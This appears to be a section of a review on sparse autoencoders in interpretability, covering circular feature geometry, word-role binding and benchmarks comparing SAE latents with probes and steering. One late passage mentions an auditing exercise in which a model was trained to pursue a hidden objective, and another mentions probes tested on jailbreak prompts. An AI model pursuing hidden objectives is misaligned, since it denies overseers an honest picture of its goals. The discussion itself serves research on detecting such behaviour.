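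Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn such codes too, but didn't test any. Lee and colleagues' survey of work up to the end of 2025 lists this kind of code only for the GRU, so there is no established example in a transformer. Transformers also need it less in this task, because attention lets them look back at each symbol instead of storing the sequence in one vector. But a language model has to fit many more features into its residual stream than there are dimensions, and GRUs learned the onion code when space was short.

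### Two ways for an SAE to cover a circle

If a transformer stores weekdays on a circle, an SAE can still rebuild them from straight directions. The circle that Engels and colleagues found also has a third dimension, which measures intensity, so together the points form a cone. At a fixed intensity, write the day at angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ, 1). Ignoring the usual scaling to length one, three dictionary vectors are enough:

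| Dictionary vector | Strength |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | (1 + cos θ)/3 |
| (−1, 1.73, 1) | (1 + cos(θ − 120°))/3 |
| (−1, −1.73, 1) | (1 + cos(θ + 120°))/3 |

The strengths are never negative, as an SAE requires, and the three terms add up to the right point for every θ. For Monday, for example, the strengths are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Alternatively, the SAE could learn seven dictionary vectors, one for each day, and activate only one at a time. This needs more latents but gives a lower L0, so the usual training objective may favor it if the dictionary has enough latents.

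Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold (here, a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere). In global capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. In local tiling, each latent responds to one part of it. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping latents are active but no small group covers the manifold.

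Tiling leaves some error between the tiles. If the SAE represents a time halfway between Monday and Tuesday by averaging the latents for those two days, the result falls about 10% short of the circle's radius. With 14 latents around the circle, the gap would be about 2.5%, so a larger dictionary reduces the error but does not remove it. Curvature can therefore contribute to the part of an activation vector that an SAE leaves unexplained, but this example does not show how much it contributes in practice.

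Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and days, they picked the latents that best reconstructed each concept and added them one at a time. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that each concept's manifold needs, so the SAEs had not captured the manifolds with compact groups of latents. When the concept was years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the decade and others that fired on years with the same last digit.

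Gurnee and colleagues' results for character counts are more favourable. Ten latents, with two or three active at a time, closely reconstructed the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the dictionary vectors. One latent fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The latents gave the researchers a starting point after an earlier attempt using only probes and swaps had made little progress. But no single latent explains how the model compares the count with the line width, which was easier to understand from the curve.

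Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's cosine test could give misleading results for these same latents, because the overlap between them is part of the curve's structure. Neighbouring latents had similar dictionary vectors, latents further apart had negative cosines, and latents further apart still had positive cosines again.

Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds without using labels by looking at which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each one fires. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty about scientific measurements. On three manifolds with three latents each, it separated the groups much better than Engels and colleagues' method, which compares dictionary vectors. This test was small, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable.

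### Who sees whom

A plain sum of concepts also fails to capture word order. "The linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist" contain the same words, so adding one fixed vector per word gives the same result for both sentences. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models instead bind each word, called a filler, to its role in the sentence. They use tensor product representations, an earlier method for representing structure in vectors.

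In a toy version, let "linguist" be (1, 0) and "chef" be (0, 1), and use the same two vectors for the roles of subject and object. Binding multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a small table of numbers:

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| linguist | 1 | 0 |
| chef | 0 | 1 |

This table represents the linguist seeing the chef. Swapping "linguist" and "chef" moves the ones to the other two cells. Multiplying the table by the subject vector (1, 0) identifies the subject by returning (1, 0), the vector for "linguist". A linear map turns the cells of the table into an activation vector.

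Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences, and to six transformers processing sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object pattern. When they replaced the recurrent networks' stored vectors with the formula's predictions, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. For the transformers, R² was above 0.90 in three embedding models and above 0.60 in three language models, including Qwen3-8B. They also used the formula to build linear probes and word analogies that worked about as well as the usual ones.

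The fit is good evidence that the contributions of subject, verb and object combine by addition, but weaker evidence for the binding itself. A model with a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, such as "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object", could fit the training sentences at least as well because it has fewer restrictions. A stronger test is whether the formula can predict pairs that were not in the training sentences from their parts.

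The onion code is an extreme case of the same formula, in which each role is a single number and binding only rescales the symbol. A network can read one role independently of the others only if the role vectors are linearly independent. Two or more single numbers are never linearly independent, so the small GRUs have to read their symbols in order.

### Which version of the hypothesis fails

A feature that needs more than one direction can still be linear under Olah's rules of addition and scaling. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree, and changed their paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

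A revised version of the hypothesis replaces each direction in the sparse sum with a small subspace, but still has only a few of very many features active at once. One could also keep the original equation by counting each axis of the plane as a separate direction, but the strengths along these axes, such as 0.62 and 0.78 for a particular day, would have no separate meaning.

The counterexamples therefore refute different claims:

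| Evidence | Claim it refutes | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, helices and curves in transformers | Every feature has a single direction | Every feature lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace |
| Onion code in small GRUs | Every feature in a neural network has its own linear subspace | The same claim restricted to transformers |
| Word order in sentences | A word adds the same vector whatever its role | Each pair of word and role has its own direction |

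None of these exceptions refutes the weak hypothesis. Refuting the strong hypothesis as Smith worded it would require estimating how common such exceptions are, which the searches so far can't do.

The curves are a bigger problem for the claim that there is one correct list of directions. The three dictionary vectors for the weekdays work equally well after any rotation around the axis of the cone, with the same number of latents. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because the three are almost always active together, which violates the theorem's condition on the inputs. Two SAEs could therefore learn different vectors for the weekdays and both reconstruct every day perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason SAEs with different seeds disagree. If they are right, researchers should compare the subspaces that groups of latents span, because matching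 latents one by one would count two equally good descriptions of the same circle as a disagreement.

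## How SAE latents compare with simpler methods

Two SAEs can represent the same circle of weekdays with different vectors and reconstruct it equally well, so inspecting a dictionary can't show whether its latents are the model's own features. Researchers have therefore also asked how useful the latents are. If the latents were the model's own features, they should help people detect concepts in activation vectors and change the model's behaviour better than methods that use no information about those features.

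With few labelled texts, a linear probe can easily rely on a coincidence, such as most of the food words starting with C. If an SAE has a clean "food" latent, a classifier only has to choose that latent and a threshold, so it should need fewer examples. A few food words with other initials are enough to rule out the latent for words starting with C. Steering with the food latent's dictionary vector should affect only food, while a difference of means also contains whatever else differed between the two sets of texts.

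When SAE latents fail such a test, the result is weaker evidence against concept directions than it looks. The model may have a direction that the SAE missed because its dictionary was poor, or mixed with others because its L0 was too low. The baseline may also be nearly perfect already, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Or the model may not have a single feature for the concept the experimenter chose. For example, it might represent fraud, weapons and self-harm separately and have no feature for "harmful intent". A probe can combine several directions to fit that label, but no single latent will match it. Success can also be misleading. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with random dictionary vectors classified text almost as well as fully trained ones.

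### Probing 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about reading in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary methods, including dense probes, which use the whole activation vector. As they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they expected latents to help most where the right dense probe is difficult to learn. They therefore made the task harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test texts that differ systematically from the training texts.

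SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but with 113 datasets, a method that is no better than its rivals will win some by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested ensembles, which draw on several methods. If the wins reflected a real advantage, adding SAE probes to an ensemble of ordinary methods should have improved it. The researchers could not design an ensemble with SAE probes that consistently beat ensembles without them.

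They also tried using latents to find accidental correlations in a dataset, to spot badly labelled data, and to classify a text from all its tokens instead of the last one. The latents looked promising in each case until simple methods achieved similar results. In the last case, the baseline was weak because a dense probe that sees only the final token has less information than a probe that pools latents over the whole text. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank once the dense probe could also pool tokens, using learned attention. Some published positive results for SAE classifiers on Gemma also come from comparisons with a last-token baseline, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling can't explain the whole disagreement, since both studies examined it.

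According to the post, early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, but the improvement disappeared each time the team worked hard on a baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, and two of them had helped to build Gemma Scope, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the findings. The study is good evidence that current latents add little to classification when the concept is known and labels exist. It covers a wide range of concepts, so one badly chosen label can't explain the result, but a dictionary that misses or mixes many features still could.

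### New jailbreaks and a change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a narrower test in 2025 with a direct use in safety. Lewis Smith (whose essay questioned the strong hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the probes on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They explain in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that they had thought a probe limited to a few good latents would be less likely to rely on minor accidental correlations, and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

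Dense linear probes performed almost perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse. The team concluded that linear probes are very effective and need little compute. It lost some confidence in its argument for sparse probes and made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

The baseline was nearly perfect, so the SAE had little room to beat it. The SAE's loss is still informative because the activation vectors contained linearly readable information about harmful intent that the SAE probes failed to use. This could result from a problem the team describes, in which latents with a clear meaning often fail to activate where their concept is present, as the L latent does on "lion".

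Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the method, argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-defined tasks, high-quality labels and test data much like the training data. This criticism does not fit the two studies well, since one added wrong labels and changed the test data, and the other tested on new jailbreaks. Data from a working product may still be messy in ways that neither study reproduced.

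### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both reading and steering. It used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and for each layer sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them written by a language model to contain the concept. The test texts included hard negatives, in which a related word appears in another sense.

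The score for detection is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added a multiple of the concept's vector. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

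score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response's overall score is zero if any of its three ratings is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later run of the benchmark. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The response scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

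The table gives averages over the four layers in Wu and colleagues' study.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
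| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The concepts came from the latents' own labels, which should have favoured the SAEs. Yet choosing each latent by how well it separated the training texts, instead of by its label, raised the SAEs' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the deficit in detection therefore came from poor labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. Counting words, without using the model, scores 0.914, so a high detection score is also little evidence that a method has found the model's features.

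The steering results are the more informative ones. Prompting steers best, but developers train these models to follow instructions, so this has little bearing on whether latents are features. The comparison with other directions matters more. ReFT-r1 steers by adding a multiple of one vector, as an SAE latent does, and scores more than three times as high. A single direction can therefore often control a concept, but the SAE's direction is usually not the best one for steering. ReFT-r1's training rewards the right output, so its success doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction it learns.

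Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE latents, as expected if the best vector for detecting a concept differs from the best one for changing it. Difference of means had a modest advantage over SAE latents, scoring higher on about 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were at a disadvantage because they came from the base model, while the test used the instruction-tuned version.

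Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss another benchmark with a wider gap. The task was to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, and the score combined language and relevance. A difference of means computed on raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one computed on SAE latents. The best settings for the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

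### A reply with better labels

If poor labels explain the SAEs' results, better ones should improve them. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and predicted the tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions against the real tags with a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common a tag is. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with a low estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

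They steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B with these latents. On several forums, the scores were about as high as those AxBench reported for LoRA, which were close to 0.6 on this model. The original SAE scores were 0.19 and 0.14. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone. The method also worked at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had left out while developing it. A random sample of latents with Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the gain didn't come from an easier test set-up.

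Part of the gain came from picking better latents, not just from better labels, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. AxBench measures how well a typical labelled latent works, while the reply measures how well the best-matched ones do. Jørgensen and Hansen also list tuning the steering strength for each latent as a difference, assuming that AxBench used one value for all of them. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept.

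The reply's evidence does not fully support the claim in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also scored better with the new tags, probably because the tags are simpler concepts. LoRA and difference of means might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen took those scores from AxBench's original concepts and did not rerun the methods on the tags. Their procedure also needs labelled texts, which removes the main practical advantage of an SAE. Anyone with posts tagged "baseball" could calculate a difference of means directly.

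The result is more useful as evidence about the latents. Removing the step that estimates a latent's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen for when they fire also tended to cause the matching behaviour, although nothing in SAE training requires this. The SAEs in the main test had an L0 of about 10, far below the value near 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma-2-2B, and SAEs with a higher L0 did about as well. If a low L0 mixes features, this apparently did little harm to the best-matched latents.

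It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model. The judge also makes mistakes. With a latent for cavalry turned up, the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken to be about a horse, but the judge found no trace of the concept.

### Latents for reasoning, errors and single words

AxBench's concepts are mostly concrete, and labels are harder to check for an abstract concept like reasoning. Several studies had found "reasoning latents" by looking for latents more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But such solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these words alone were enough to activate the latents.

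Ma and colleagues studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text, relative to its spread. They found the tokens on which each latent was most active, then inserted a few of those tokens into non-reasoning text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. They tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each latent by the strongest effect, which raises these shares somewhat.

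For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased solutions so that the latents no longer activated. No latent met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. In a small additional test, steering with such latents barely changed benchmark results.

Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose reasoning text adds two components of about length 5 to the activation vector. One is a cue like "wait", which always has the same direction. The other varies with the content of the argument and is spread randomly over 100 perpendicular directions, with a typical strength of 0.5 along each. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 subtracts 1 from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. This reduces the cue's strength to 4 and nearly all the others to zero, so the sparse code keeps 64%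 of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the other component's. The example is idealised and assumes a fixed dictionary. They offer it as motivation for their tests, not as a description of SAE training.

The experiments are strong evidence that the latents are mislabeled, but weaker evidence that they don't match the model's features. Any method that ranks latents by how well they separate the two kinds of text will put a latent for "wait" near the top, even if the dictionary is perfect. That latent may match one of the model's features but have the wrong label, like the "coffee" latent that fired on "coffin". The model may also have no single feature for reasoning, since people use the word for many different operations.

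A latent can also predict a behaviour without causing it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded latents in two Gemma 3 models on eight datasets, varying the prompt's format and the order of the options. Many latents predicted errors, but some did so by tracking irrelevant details, such as whether the correct option was labelled A. The researchers discarded any latent that ranked in the top fifth on one of four measures of this tracking.

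Nourbakhsh and colleagues then set the remaining latents to zero, to their average or to higher values, and measured the margin between the model's scores for the correct letter and the best wrong one. Editing the selected latents moved this margin more than editing random active latents did. It also corrected more wrong answers, but still only rarely, and the same edit could move the margin in opposite directions after a harmless change of format. An adaptation of an existing error detector also predicted mistakes, but 95.5% of the latents it relied on failed the screening. They conclude that the selected latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not the mechanism that produces errors.

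Results are best for latents with the simplest labels. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, so the correct label is obvious. They searched 3.9 million latents in six models, then ablated single-token latents at every layer in seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, ablation significantly lowered the model's score for the word. In early layers, ablation mainly disrupted later processing, while in late layers it changed the output directly.

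Most of the individual effects are small. For latents that respond to numbers, the word's score dropped by 0.52 on average, which reduces its odds relative to an unaffected word by about 41%. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.06, or about 6%, and only 13% of these latents changed the score by more than 0.1. Part of the effect in late layers is also nearly automatic, because Cho and colleagues chose latents whose dictionary vectors resemble a word's embedding, and the Gemma models also use the embeddings to score possible next words. Subtracting a vector similar to a word's embedding will usually lower that word's score.

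The role of a latent also depends on who trained the SAE. In comparisons on the same base model, ablating latents from Gemma Scope or from a separate group of BatchTopK SAEs made words hard to recover. With Llama Scope, the word ended up within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a word that had ranked tenth would still be in the top twenty. The activation function didn't explain the difference, so other details of training are the likely cause. The Llama Scope result fits Jørgensen and Hansen's failure to steer with those SAEs. A claim that the model needs a latent may therefore hold for one dictionary but not another. However, a redundant latent may still be real, because a model may use a feature and also have a second route to the same answer.

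### Discovery, circuits and audits

All these tests start with a concept that someone has already named. The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label, such as the uncertainty about scientific measurements that Bhalla and colleagues found. Gurnee and colleagues' work on character counts is one of the few cases where researchers tried simpler methods first and found them insufficient, though their final explanation relied on the curve rather than on individual latents.

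Defenders of SAEs also use latents to trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a model gets from its input to its output. A probe finds a concept at one place in the network, while a circuit should show what produces the concept and what it affects. Anthropic's 2025 circuit work moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector from that same vector, whereas a transcoder predicts a component's output from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation. Successful circuit tracing with transcoders is therefore better evidence for sparse descriptions in general than for any particular SAE's dictionary.

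Lamsiyah and colleagues say researchers should test proposed links between latents by intervention and show what latents add over neurons or attention heads. Results can depend heavily on details such as the prompt template. In one study of sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, F1 improved by 37 points with one template and 3 with another.

Unsupervised methods suit audits because an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In an exercise published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. SAEs were among the tools, but searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. An outside auditor without the training data couldn't use that baseline, so the comparison matters more for a developer auditing its own model.

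### When an SAE is worth the cost

In a survey published in October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues favor simpler methods for most known targets. The same four researchers wrote the study of wrong answers, so the two papers are not independent. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe, given the same number of labels as the SAE, to predict a concept that someone can label. They recommend trying directions taken from the raw activations before turning to an SAE to control the output. They consider an SAE more compelling when researchers need a detailed vocabulary reusable across many questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in precision or efficiency.

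They attribute many of the conflicting results to differences in the task, the baseline and the information each method receives. Two tasks can even use the same latents in opposite ways. Someone who wants a model to answer in Hindi needs to strengthen the representation of the language, while someone building a multilingual search engine wants to remove it so that texts with the same meaning match. A good score on either task would not show that the model itself uses those latents in that way.

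Lamsiyah and colleagues propose measuring the dictionary's own contribution by testing several SAEs under the same rules for selecting latents and deciding when to intervene, then comparing them with probes and raw directions given equal labels and tuning. AxBench and its reply do not meet this standard because they selected different latents for different concepts. Running difference of means and LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags would be an easy first step.
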